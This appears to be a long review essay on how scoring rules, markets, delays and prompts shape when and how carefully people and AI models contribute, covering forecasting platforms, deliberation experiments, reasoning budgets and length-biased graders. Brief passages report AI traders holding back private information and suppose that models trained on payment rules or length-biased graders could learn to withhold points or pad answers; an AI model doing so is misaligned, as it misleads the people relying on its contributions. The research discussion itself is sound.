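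A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for a trader who reports once, but a trader with several turns can profit by misleading the others early and correcting them later. *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2013) shows that when traders hold independent pieces of information, each tries to reveal theirs last. It also cites a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami (2010) in which people behaved much as the theory predicts when everyone knew the order of trading in advance. The match was less clear when people traded in no fixed order, as they do in forums.

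### Batches and small differences in speed

Financial exchanges have a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. Most process orders one at a time, so a trader who reacts to public news slightly before everyone else can buy at an outdated price. Trading firms therefore spend heavily on speed that doesn't help anyone learn what a share is worth. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and executes them together at a single price. Orders in the same batch compete on price, so arriving first gives no advantage.

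A speed advantage now matters only if news breaks so close to the end of a batch that the faster trader can get an order in and the slower one can't. If a batch lasts 100 milliseconds and the advantage is 0.1 milliseconds, that window is one-thousandth of the batch.

A forum could copy this by collecting answers for an hour and publishing them all at once in random order. Someone who wrote for fifty minutes would then be at no timing disadvantage to someone who wrote for two. But this removes the reward for being early only within each hour. Someone who needs three days still posts late, and a user whose contribution is worth more after others have posted still has a reason to wait for the next batch.

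### Waiting without thinking

These models offer less support for slow deliberation than they may seem to. Users who wait in the question-and-answer game are withholding information they could have posted at the start, and they don't use the time to check or improve it. Jain and colleagues assume that posting takes no effort and that each piece of information has a fixed value, so if everyone waits, the asker gets the same information later. They therefore call immediate posting the efficient outcome.

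The theory shows that a reward rule alone can make people delay, so the time they take is poor evidence of how hard they thought. A designer who wants more thought therefore can't count a rule as a success because it makes people wait. A rule that makes everyone post immediately isn't necessarily good either, since it would also hurry a contributor who needed a day to check a source, and the model doesn't include that loss.

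*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to modelling deliberation, because its experts choose whether to make the effort to explain themselves. Explanations matter in the model because people's information overlaps. Suppose two experts each put an event at 80%, starting from even odds. If they relied on separate evidence, the combined probability is about 94%. If they read the same report, it is still 80%. Someone combining the two forecasts needs the experts' reasons to tell these cases apart.

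An explanation helps later readers but not the person who writes it, so writers need to be rewarded. In the proposed scheme, experts report one after another to a supervisor, who updates a forecast after each report. Each expert's reward depends on how much the report improved the forecast. An expert could move the forecast just as far by giving a number without an explanation, so the supervisor has to commit in advance to ignoring any report without reasons. That commitment could be hard to keep, because a bare number from a well-informed expert is still useful and the supervisor is also rewarded for accurate forecasts. Each expert reports only once, at a set time, so the scheme deals with effort but not with rushing or waiting.

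### Paying for evidence

Evidence markets add a second payment to an ordinary prediction market. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, let traders submit evidence, a probability or both. The payment for a trade is

payment = β(new) × log(new probability of the outcome) − β(old) × log(old probability of the outcome)

where β sets the size of the stakes and shrinks as good evidence accumulates. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so lowering β brings in money even for someone who leaves the probability alone. If new evidence cuts β from $100 to $90 while the market stands at 50%, the contributor earns $6.93 whichever way the question turns out. At 90% the expected payment is only $3.25, because evidence is worth more when the market is unsure.

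Hossain and colleagues treat evidence as free to acquire and call this an open problem. It matters here because duplicate evidence should earn nothing under their scheme, so someone who spends another day checking a document risks finding that a rival has already submitted it. The market could easily recreate the early-answer advantage for evidence, though they have not modelled this effect.

The proposal uses a language model to judge the quality of evidence, because other traders may have money at stake in the result. For questions with an outside answer, the model gives a probability before and after reading the evidence, and a larger change counts as better evidence. A false document shouldn't change a knowledgeable judge's probability, but a convincing forgery might.

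For questions without an outside answer, a lottery weighted by the collected evidence settles the market. Suppose traders are betting on which of two AI models is better at some task, and one model passes 80% of the submitted test questions and the other 60%. To stop a trader who holds 5% of the evidence from shifting the two models' odds by more than a combined 0.1 by withholding it, the proof requires a lottery so random that the better model wins only about 60% of the time. The operator can still read the scores directly. The scheme comes with proofs but no experiment.

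Self-resolving markets settle questions with unverifiable outcomes by using a later forecast in place of the truth. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), the market has a fixed chance of ending after each report, so a 5% chance gives an average of 20 reports. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on how much they moved the forecast towards the final one. Those other forecasters can't profit by trying to mislead the final forecaster, who has seen every earlier report, because enough independent information has arrived since their turns.

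Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, but only under demanding assumptions. Everyone must begin with the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly and hold information that is independent once the outcome is fixed. Such information is a form of substitutes, so the result doesn't cover complements, the case in which people hold back. Forecasters also get only one turn each and can't choose when to take it.

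There is little evidence from practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, discusses a market on scientific replications that predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so the market doesn't show how people behave when they know their pay depends only on later opinions. According to the review, there is no other reason to expect an ordinary market settled at its own closing price to work, since nothing outside the market anchors that price. Random stopping and flat fees are meant to address this problem, but they have not yet been shown to work with real traders.

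Carroll mechanisms are meant to reward people for saying what would change their minds. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) explores a version in which a trader can gain extra influence by backing a claim and naming a counterpoint that would defeat it. Brown and McCormick call this restaking. Other traders can bet that she wouldn't change her mind, and she can prove them wrong by switching sides if the counterpoint holds up.

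Openness is easy to fake. Someone can support a satellite launch and promise to reconsider if the Earth turns out to be flat. Brown and McCormick conclude that restaking should pay only when traders had taken the counterpoint seriously, the counterpoint then lost support, and its relevance to the claim became clearer. They found no way to build this into a market without opening it to damaging attacks. For example, wealthy traders could use the bets against sincerity to suppress honest restakers. They tested only the underlying market numerically, and they recommend going back to decide what the system is for.

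### When the contributors are AI models

These theorems all assume that contributors pursue the payment and work out how to get more of it. That simplification is reasonable for traders with money at stake but less safe for language models, since promises of money had no detectable effect on the models that Belotti and colleagues tested.

The most direct evidence comes from *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), which ran 4,076 prediction markets among teams of three AI traders. Each trader received private clues, and the traders' combined clues settled the question. Telling the traders to maximise their profit over all their turns, instead of just the current one, made no significant difference to accuracy. They may still have followed the instruction, because the theory predicts an accurate final price in both cases. Markets with nine rounds were no more accurate than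 markets with three.

The traders' messages suggest that they held information back, since in 99% of markets their public comments were on average much shorter than their private notes. But they didn't time it sensibly. They became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when the market had nine rounds, as if each of those rounds were the last. They were no more open on their own last turn, when honesty could no longer hurt them. Galanis concludes that they could not plan ahead. Their secrecy resembles the delay in the theory but doesn't seem to come from the same calculation, so changing the payment rule might not remove it. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and later ones may plan better.

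*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusion in a different kind of market. In auctions where buyers and sellers both post offers, AI agents' prices converged less well to the theoretical level than people's do. A rule that has worked well for human traders may therefore need testing again with models.

A payment rule can also serve as a training reward. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) evaluates and trains language models using peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict other participants' answers, and reports that the method resists deception. Training on a payment rule could also reproduce the problems described above. A model trained to win under a best-answer rule might learn to save its most useful point for the last round, and debaters trained by reward could learn something similar.

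People running AI agents can have every agent answer before it sees any other answer, an option most forums lack. Du and colleagues' group debates work this way, so no model can gain by posting first or by waiting to read the rest, though a model can still leave something out of its answer.

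## Longer thought before each contribution

A reward rule can make contributors wait without making them think. Some experiments test the effect of extra thought more directly, by giving people more time to judge something or by interrupting them just before they post.

### Judging headlines in a hurry

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked 1,012 people recruited online whether each of 16 headlines from social media was accurate. Half the headlines were false. Most participants judged each headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds and had to keep a pattern of five dots in mind, which uses up working memory that careful reasoning needs. They then saw the same headline with no time limit and no dots.

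On the second look, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The regression coefficients imply that the odds of believing a false headline fell by about a third. Someone who believed 30% of the false headlines in a hurry would believe about 23% after thinking. The improvement was about the same whether or not a headline suited the participant's politics. A separate test of 623 people, using politically neutral headlines, also found that thinking helped them tell true from false.

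However, the rushed first answer still affected people's revised judgments. A comparison group judged each headline only once, with no time limit. Among headlines that went against their politics, this group believed fewer false ones and more true ones than the people who had answered quickly and then revised. A site that collects quick reactions and then asks people to reconsider may lose some of the benefit of reconsidering.

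In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) tested time pressure alone, without the dots. They asked 760 Americans to judge whether each of 32 headlines was true and paid them a small bonus for each correct answer. People with a six-second limit got 69.6% right and people without one got 72.7%, a difference of about one headline in 32. Time pressure made people less accurate on both true and false headlines, so the one-sided pattern in the earlier experiment may depend on how researchers restrict thought.

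Both experiments compare a rushed look at a headline with a normal, brief one. In Sultan's pilot study, people with no time limit took a median of 6.9 seconds per headline, and Bago's team chose a seven-second limit because that was the average time people needed to read one. We can therefore learn little from the results about somebody who spends an afternoon checking sources. The results also show a limit on what a designer can do, since people given unlimited time may use very little of it.

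The effect seems to hold outside the laboratory. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, sent fresh headlines to 110 people's phones three times a day for two weeks. A language model had inserted false information into some of them. When people had seven seconds to read an item, they rated false news 0.22 points more accurate on a five-point scale, even though they had unlimited time to choose the rating. Their ratings of true news didn't change significantly. The gap between their ratings of true and false news shrank by about a quarter, from 1.09 points to 0.82. But the reading limit had no significant effect on whether people said they would share an item.

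### When thinking strengthens a prior belief

People might also use extra thought to defend what they already believe. The best-known evidence is an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people a table of results from a fictional study of gun control. Reading the table correctly took some arithmetic. People who were good with numbers did better than others when the right answer suited their politics, but had no advantage when it didn't.

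The finding has not replicated well. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand repeated the experiment with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Participants did show political bias, as they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their side. But people who were good with numbers were more accurate whichever side the answer favored, and they were no more biased than other participants. Of the ten earlier replications the paper lists, one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results.

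Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, also did not find the effect for political identity in a study of 1,000 adults, but did find it for people's prior attitudes to the issue. Showing the figures on number lines instead of in a table raised accuracy by 75%. A clearer display may therefore help readers more than extra time with a confusing one.

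These studies compare people with different abilities, so they can't show what happens when similar people think for longer. *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) tested that directly in two experiments with 1,007 and 1,266 Americans. Participants read six short arguments, three supporting the scientific consensus on climate change and three against it, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Some had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a dot pattern, and the rest could take their time.

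Time to think increased disagreement over the sceptical arguments. People who accepted human-caused climate change agreed with those arguments about 8 points less when they could take their time, while people who denied it agreed with them more, by 13 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second. Thinking time made no significant difference to how either group rated the arguments for the consensus. The estimates for deniers are less certain because they made up only about 15% of the sample, but the effect was in the same direction in both experiments.

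Once the researchers took prior beliefs into account, extra thought did not increase the influence of political party. They suspect that participants were honestly trying to judge an unfamiliar claim by what they already knew. In a follow-up with 4,733 people, the arguments participants found least familiar were those on which thinking time had most increased the influence of prior beliefs. Distrusting a surprising argument that conflicts with everything one has read is often reasonable, but it leads someone who has read mostly misinformation further from the truth.

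This also helps explain the headline results. Most people know enough to notice that a fabricated headline is implausible if they stop to think about it, but few know enough about ancient temperature records to spot what is wrong with a sceptical argument about them. Extra time helps people use what they already know. To gain new knowledge, they need something more, such as the briefing materials in a deliberative poll.

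### Prompts before posting and sharing

The largest test of a pause took place on Twitter in early 2021. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) enrolled 219,052 users over six weeks, each of whom had written a reply that Twitter's software classed as probably offensive. When users in a randomly chosen half pressed "Reply" on such a message, they saw a screen that asked them to review it and let them edit, delete or send it anyway. The other half did not see the screen.

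Users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, or 5.80 per person compared with 6.20. Their total number of replies did not fall, so the prompt didn't seem to drive people out of conversations. The prompt also had some effect beyond the reply being written. Over the six weeks, 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group wrote five or more offensive drafts, and strangers' answers to the prompted messages were slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9% compared with 3.1%).

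People who saw the prompt sent 69% of the messages unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Of 100 revisions that the researchers examined, 37 were less offensive than the original, three were more offensive and 60 were about the same. In 18 of those 60, the writer had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The same software both triggered the prompt and counted the offensive replies, so if it missed the disguised words, part of the headline 6.4% reflects changed spelling rather than less offensive replies. People also became more likely to send their message unchanged each time they saw the prompt.

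The experiment can't separate the effect of the pause from that of the warning, because everyone who was delayed also saw a screen implying that their message might be offensive. *Key to Kindness* (2024), which tested similar prompts in a phone keyboard, varied how much effort people needed to get past them. Messages became less toxic after a prompt. The amount of effort mattered when the prompt appeared as people pressed send, but when it appeared while they were typing, an easy prompt worked about as well as a laborious one. This suggests that the warning accounts for much of the effect.

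All of this concerns civility, and a polite reply can be false. Katsaros and colleagues did not check whether the revised messages were more accurate.

Prompts about sharing news bear more directly on accuracy. In 2020 Twitter began asking people who were about to share an article whether they wanted to read it first. According to Twitter's figures, reported in The Next Web's *Twitter will soon call you out for retweeting articles* (2020), people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and the number who opened an article before sharing it rose by 33%. Some people decided not to share an article after opening it. Twitter didn't say whether people shared less false news, and opening an article is weak evidence of having read it.

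Other prompts ask directly about truth. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) reports that people in online experiments were less willing to share false headlines when they had to explain why a headline was true or false. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review, reports that prompts about accuracy cut intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to a control group. It adds that other researchers dispute such results and that nobody knows how well the prompts work after repeated use. Twitter's experience with offensive replies gives some reason to expect the effect to fade.

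People told to explain a judgement have something specific to think about, which a delay alone doesn't give them. But these experiments mostly measure what people say they would share. Shevchenko's participants believed false news more when they had less time to read, yet their intention to share it didn't change, so we can't assume that improving one improves the other.

### Slow modes

A slow mode makes each person wait a set time between messages. Chat rooms on Twitch, a site where people broadcast themselves playing video games, use it to keep fast-moving conversations readable. *Shaping Pro and Anti-Social Behavior on Twitch Through Moderation and Example-Setting* (Seering, Kraut and Dabbish, 2017) compared the 20 messages before and after each of 168 times a channel turned on slow mode. Spam, defined as messages full of capitals, symbols or Twitch's own emoticons, fell by 14.3%. The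 shares of questions and of friendly messages did not change significantly.

Even the drop in spam is uncertain. It was barely statistically significant, and moderators probably turn on slow mode when spam is unusually bad, in which case some of it would have died down anyway. Another Twitch setting, which blocks reposts of text that has already appeared, was followed by a similar fall of 14.7% without making anyone wait. A rule against repetition therefore seems to reduce it about as well as slow mode does.

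Limits on voting speed have a different purpose. In April 2018 a large Korean news site used them to try to stop organised groups from pushing political comments up the page. It capped each account at 50 votes a day and three comments per article, and imposed a ten-second pause between votes. *Fighting Abuse while Promoting Free Speech* (Jeong, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared voting on five political articles with voting on five entertainment articles, where the limits didn't apply, for half an hour before and after the change. Voting by accounts the site had identified as abusive fell by 1.8%, while voting by ordinary users rose by 2.2%. Jeong and colleagues think ordinary users voted more because they expected their votes to count for more. The site introduced all three limits at once, so the ten-second pause may have contributed nothing. The study also did not measure the quality of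 comments.

Moderators can also slow down one person instead of a whole room. In the LessWrong post *Rate limiting as a mod tool*, Ray argues that limiting how often somebody can comment is a milder response to bad behavior than a ban, but presents this as a hypothesis that might not work out. A member who can comment only once a day has some reason to choose that comment carefully. The evidence from slow modes covers how much people post and how much of it is spam, but doesn't establish that they use the wait to write something better.

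### Reasoning effort in AI models

A language model computes only while it is reading or writing tokens, so delaying its answer by an hour doesn't change the answer. To do more work on a problem, it has to write more. "Reasoning" models do this by producing intermediate text, such as trial calculations and checks, before they answer, and the length of that text is the usual measure of thinking time. A developer can set a model's budget for this text directly, without incentives, whereas a forum can give its members time to think but can't make them use it.

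Researchers call the general approach test-time scaling, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines as spending extra, controllable computation on a question without changing the trained model. The survey reports that this can substantially improve reasoning, and that a small model with a well-used computation budget sometimes beats a much larger one. But the extra computation doesn't have to go into longer thought. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes a longer chain of reasoning from repeated revision of a draft and from many independent attempts at the same question, and calls independent attempts the most common form. Their gain comes from choosing or combining answers, so no single attempt has to involve more thought.

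In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of a single chain of reasoning. When their model was about to stop early, they could block the ending and add the word "Wait", which made it continue and sometimes correct itself. With a budget of 7,320 thinking tokens, it solved 57% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. That score is old, but the trend is still useful. Accuracy rose with the budget until it levelled off or the model ran out of room for more text. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes diminishing returns at high budgets.

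Muennighoff and colleagues summarise such a curve by its average slope:

scaling = average of [accuracy(b) − accuracy(a)] / (b − a), over every pair of budgets with b larger than a

The average slope can be positive even if more thought sometimes lowers the score. Suppose a model scores 40% with 1,000 tokens, 60% with 4,000 and 50% with 8,000. Its average slope is about +1.9 percentage points per thousand tokens, although doubling the budget from 4,000 to 8,000 lowered its score by 10 points. A designer choosing a budget therefore needs to see the scores across the whole range of budgets.

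*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) collects tasks on which models did worse as they reasoned for longer. In one, the model has to count two pieces of fruit after reading an irrelevant statement about probabilities. The longer the Claude models of the time reasoned, the more such details distracted them. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions better but tended to treat a question as a famous problem that it only resembled. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, and longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but misleading clues. Giving them worked examples largely fixed this.

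The researchers built these tasks to bring out the problem, so the results show that it exists but not how common it is. Newer models may avoid these particular traps. Still, as in the climate experiments, extra thought magnified whatever the thinker was relying on. Anyone setting an AI debater's thinking budget would do well to test several budgets on the kind of question it will face, especially if its opponent can fill the debate with irrelevant material.

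### Longer answers and better grades

The length of an answer is a poor measure of how much thought went into it. A model can reason for thousands of tokens and then reply with a single number, or write a page without reasoning first. Yet graders see the finished answer and often reward its length.

In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (2025), people and language models rated descriptions of reasoners who either thought carefully or answered at once. Both groups preferred the careful reasoners. In a control study, people still preferred them when both kinds of reasoner were given the same score, such as 95%, on a reasoning test.

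*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measured the effect of answer length using AlpacaEval, a public ranking in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. GPT-4 wrote three sets of answers: one concise, one detailed and one aimed at higher quality. People and a GPT-4 judge then compared each set with the usual references, and again with references of similar length. The table shows how often each set won.

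| GPT-4's answers | People, usual references | GPT-4 judge, usual references | GPT-4 judge, statistical correction | People, similar length | GPT-4 judge, similar length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Higher quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People chose the concise answers only 10.8% of the time against the usual references, but almost three times as often against references of similar length. Some of this difference is fair, because a longer answer can contain more of what the reader needs. For one simple question, though, the GPT-4 judge preferred a long, repetitive reply, which is not what people wanted.

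The middle column uses a correction from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which AlpacaEval offers alongside the raw score. The correction fits a statistical model to the judge's choices and predicts which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. The corrected ranking of chatbots agrees better with human rankings than the raw one does, and wordier answers do less to raise a chatbot's position.

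The correction goes too far for these three sets of answers. It scores the higher-quality answers at 49.4%, below the merely detailed ones, although people preferred the higher-quality answers 66.7% of the time. People's raw choices include their own taste for length, but even when they compared answers of similar length, they chose the higher-quality set 58.9% of the time, over nine points above the corrected score. Better answers are often longer for good reasons, so a formula that removes the advantage of length can also remove some of the credit for quality. Comparing answers of similar length came within about one point of human judgement in each row, though it requires a suitable reference answer for every length.

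A grader with a length bias ranks wordy answers higher. If a developer trains a model on the same grader's choices, the model also learns to write more, whether or not it has reasoned more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* describes one attempt to prevent this, in which researchers trained the grader to predict length separately from quality, so that the reward would depend only on quality.

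## Scoring forecasts over time against what happens

A grader's preference for long answers does the most harm when nobody can check which answer was right. Forecasting platforms use questions that events will settle, such as whether a company will file to go public by March, so a persuasive essay can't make up for a poor probability.

### Proper scoring

The obvious way to score a forecast, awarding the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, someone who said 80% gets 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the example of rolling a six on a die, which has about a 17% chance. A forecaster who says 17% averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80.

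Under a proper scoring rule it doesn't. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and higher is better. For the die, an honest 17% averages −0.45 and 5% averages −0.54. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p expects a score of

q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q. Moving away from q in either direction lowers the expected score. The penalty for misplaced certainty is steep. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't.

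Log scores on yes-or-no questions are never above zero, which many users found confusing, so Metaculus rescales them. Its baseline score for these questions is

baseline = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty would earn 100. The site accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely, and says so, gets +68 or −132 and expects +28 on average. Saying 90% instead would lower the expected score to +21.

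The peer score compares forecasters with one another. It is 100 times the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's. If three people say 90%, 70% and 50% and the answer is Yes, their peer scores are about +42, +4 and −46. Because these scores add up to zero, an easy question can't give everyone a good peer score, as it can with the baseline score.

### What time-averaging rewards

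Forecasters can revise whenever they like, so a platform has to decide which of their forecasts count. Metaculus counts all of them, weights each by how long it stood, and gives a score of zero for the time before a person's first forecast. In the FAQ's example, a question stays open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster skips the first day, forecasts 40% on the second and 70% on the third, leaves it unchanged on the fourth, and raises it to 80% on the fifth. The daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

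Under this method, a forecaster who enters late can score lower than an early one despite knowing more. On a question that resolves Yes at its scheduled close, someone who forecasts 70% at the opening and never changes it scores 49. Someone who researches for the first half of the period and then forecasts 85% scores 0 for the first half and 77 for the second, which averages 38. To catch up, the researcher would need to forecast 98%. This resembles the advantage of answering early on forums, except that it comes from the scoring formula rather than other people's votes.

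But a forecaster can be both quick and careful. One who enters 70% at the opening and raises it to 85% at the midpoint scores 63, more than either of the other two. Time-averaging thus rewards people for posting a rough number early and keeping it up to date. The early number also does less harm than a hasty forum answer, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight in its group forecast. With peer scores, early entry benefits only people who expect to beat the other forecasters, because the average forecaster scores zero.

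When a question resolves early, every remaining day until the scheduled close counts as zero, so people who were right sometimes get surprisingly small scores. This rule keeps the scoring proper. Suppose a two-day question has a 30% chance of resolving Yes at the end of day one, and otherwise resolves No at the end of day two. Without the added zeros, day one would make up the whole average after a Yes but only half of it after a No, and a forecaster would do best to say 46% on day one. Adding a zero for the missing day gives day one the same weight either way, which makes an honest 30% the best forecast.

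### Hidden periods, spot scores and luck

Metaculus says it averages scores over time because it wants to give readers accurate forecasts at every moment, and averaging encourages forecasters to update. It acknowledges that a forecaster with good judgement but little spare time can score poorly just by failing to keep up with the news, which makes it harder to tell who has the best judgement.

Another problem is that people can score well by copying the group forecast, which is better than most of the individual forecasts that go into it. When Metaculus announced its current scores on LessWrong, a commenter asked whether anybody could collect endless baseline points this way. Metaculus replied that someone who constantly copied the group forecast would score highly, and that hidden periods "mitigate this issue somewhat".

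During a hidden period, which usually lasts two or three days but can last weeks in some tournaments, Metaculus doesn't show the group forecast. This keeps people from copying it, whereas Reddit's hidden scores conceal only a comment's popularity and leave the comment visible. Copying becomes possible again once the period ends. To reward early independent work more, some tournaments let the hidden period count for half or even all of a person's coverage, the share of a question's lifetime during which they had a forecast standing.

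A spot score counts only the forecast that stands at a single moment, normally when the site reveals the group forecast. Metaculus first described this as an idea for a future leaderboard, and it now uses spot scores to rank AI forecasters. In the earlier example, the researcher with 85% would earn 77 and the quick forecaster with 70% would earn 49, if the research fitted inside the hidden period. Nobody gains by entering on the first day, so this comes closer than time-averaging to treating early and late contributors alike, although somebody who needs three weeks still misses a three-day window. Forecasters also have no reason to keep their forecasts current after the scoring moment, so a site that promotes its live forecasts can't rely on spot scores alone.

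Any of these scores can reward luck. When Metaculus tried ranking people by average peer score, the winners had each answered fewer than five questions. When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had answered barely more than 30. The site now adds imaginary questions with a score of zero until a person has 40. Someone who averages +40 on five questions gets 5, and someone who averages +10 on 40 questions gets 10. This protects people who research a few dozen questions closely, but not people who research only five. Tournament prizes favour breadth more strongly, because each person's share depends on the square of their total peer score, and skipped questions add nothing to that total.

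### Whether hiding the group forecast improves it

No published experiment appears to have randomly switched Metaculus's hidden periods on and off. The closest evidence comes from Estimize, a site where professionals, amateurs and students predict companies' quarterly earnings. Da and Huang, in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, tracked how much public information each user looked at before forecasting. Users who looked at more gave less weight to their private information. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the group's average became less accurate.

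Seeing the same public number can make individual estimates more accurate but their average less accurate. Suppose 100 people each make an independent estimate with a typical error of 10. The errors mostly cancel, so the average has a typical error of about 1. If everyone then sees a public number with a typical error of 6 and moves halfway towards it, each person's typical error falls to 5.8, but the average's rises to 3.0. Everyone's estimate now includes half of the public number's error, which averaging can't remove.

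Da and Huang could not rule out from the tracking data alone that users who looked at more information differed in other ways, so they worked with Estimize on experiments that restricted what people could see for randomly chosen stocks and users. The experiments confirmed that independent forecasts produce a more accurate average. According to WashU Olin's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the average beat Wall Street's consensus nearly 57% of the time when users could see one another's estimates, and did better when they couldn't. Estimize began hiding the estimates in November 2015.

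This is a true exposure effect, and it supports hidden periods on platforms whose product is the pooled forecast. The support is weaker where readers rely on individual forecasters, who do better when they can see the crowd's forecasts. Also, many people can estimate earnings from partly private knowledge, but if forecasters all read the same three news stories, hiding their answers from one another preserves less private information.

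### Small, frequent updates

The richest data on how people revise forecasts come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 of the project's forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The forecasters worked alone and could not see anyone else's predictions. The project scored each forecast with another proper rule, the Brier score, in the version 2 × (1 − p)², where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. It averaged each person's score over the days a question was open and used the group's average for any day before their first forecast, so starting late did not worsen an average forecaster's score.

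The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. An untrained forecaster with typical habits would have a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better). One who made 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.7 would score about 0.33, and so would one whose updates averaged 10 percentage points instead of 20. Forecasters who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than those who rarely did so.

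How often forecasters update and how large their updates are seem to reflect different things. Forecasters who updated often were no more accurate than others at first but finished well ahead. They also logged in more often and clicked on more news links. Those who made small updates were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct. They scored higher on tests of reasoning but did not read more news.

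Atanasov and colleagues warn against reading their results as advice to update in small steps. When they recalculated everyone's final forecasts with smaller updates, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Updates 20% to 30% larger than the real ones would have improved accuracy by 0.3%.

The evidence on training is stronger because the project randomly assigned about half of its participants to receive it. The training took around an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, combine sources, and revise when news arrived. It improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10% in each of the four seasons. Trained forecasters also made 12% smaller updates and updated 15% more often, though chance could explain the difference in frequency.

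Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller updates account for 29% of the benefit of training, with a confidence interval from 9% to 55%. This estimate is less reliable than the finding that training helped, because the project randomised who received training but not the size of their updates. If training gave people better starting forecasts, they would have needed smaller corrections and scored better even if correction size itself had no effect. Forecasters clearly benefited from an hour of training in how to think about a question, but a rule about how often or how far to revise remains untested.

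### Teams, polls and markets

The Good Judgment Project also tested ways of combining forecasts. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 paper led by Atanasov, reports an experiment with more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned people to a prediction market or to a poll, where they stated probabilities alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts.

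The result changed when the researchers gave more weight to poll forecasts from people with good track records and habits that suggested accuracy. With this weighting, polls of teams of up to 15 people produced the most accurate predictions of all, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. This part of the improvement is a selection effect, because the weighting is applied to forecasts that people have already made. A market does something similar without a formula, because traders who are often right accumulate money and move prices further.

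Teammates see one another's views, but they can also share reasons and divide up the research, whereas Estimize users mostly saw numbers. This difference may explain why teams succeed despite the Estimize result. A platform could also keep teams separate, so that each discusses the question internally while the errors of different teams stay partly independent.

### AI forecasters and human experts

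Some of these problems are smaller with AI. A bot can easily update its forecasts every hour, so time-averaging wouldn't penalise it as it does people who are too busy with work to update often. An organiser can also hide other entrants' forecasts from it throughout the contest.

Metaculus scores forecasts against outcomes in FutureEval, a series of tournaments that compares AI bots with ten professional-level human forecasters (Pros). The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. For the main comparison, Metaculus forms a team of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and, for yes-or-no questions, takes each side's median forecast. It then computes a head-to-head score, where zero is a tie and a negative number means the Pros were more accurate. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026)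 reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, a gap that chance could easily produce. The best individual people still lead, but by less than before. Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer, compared with nine of the top ten in the spring.

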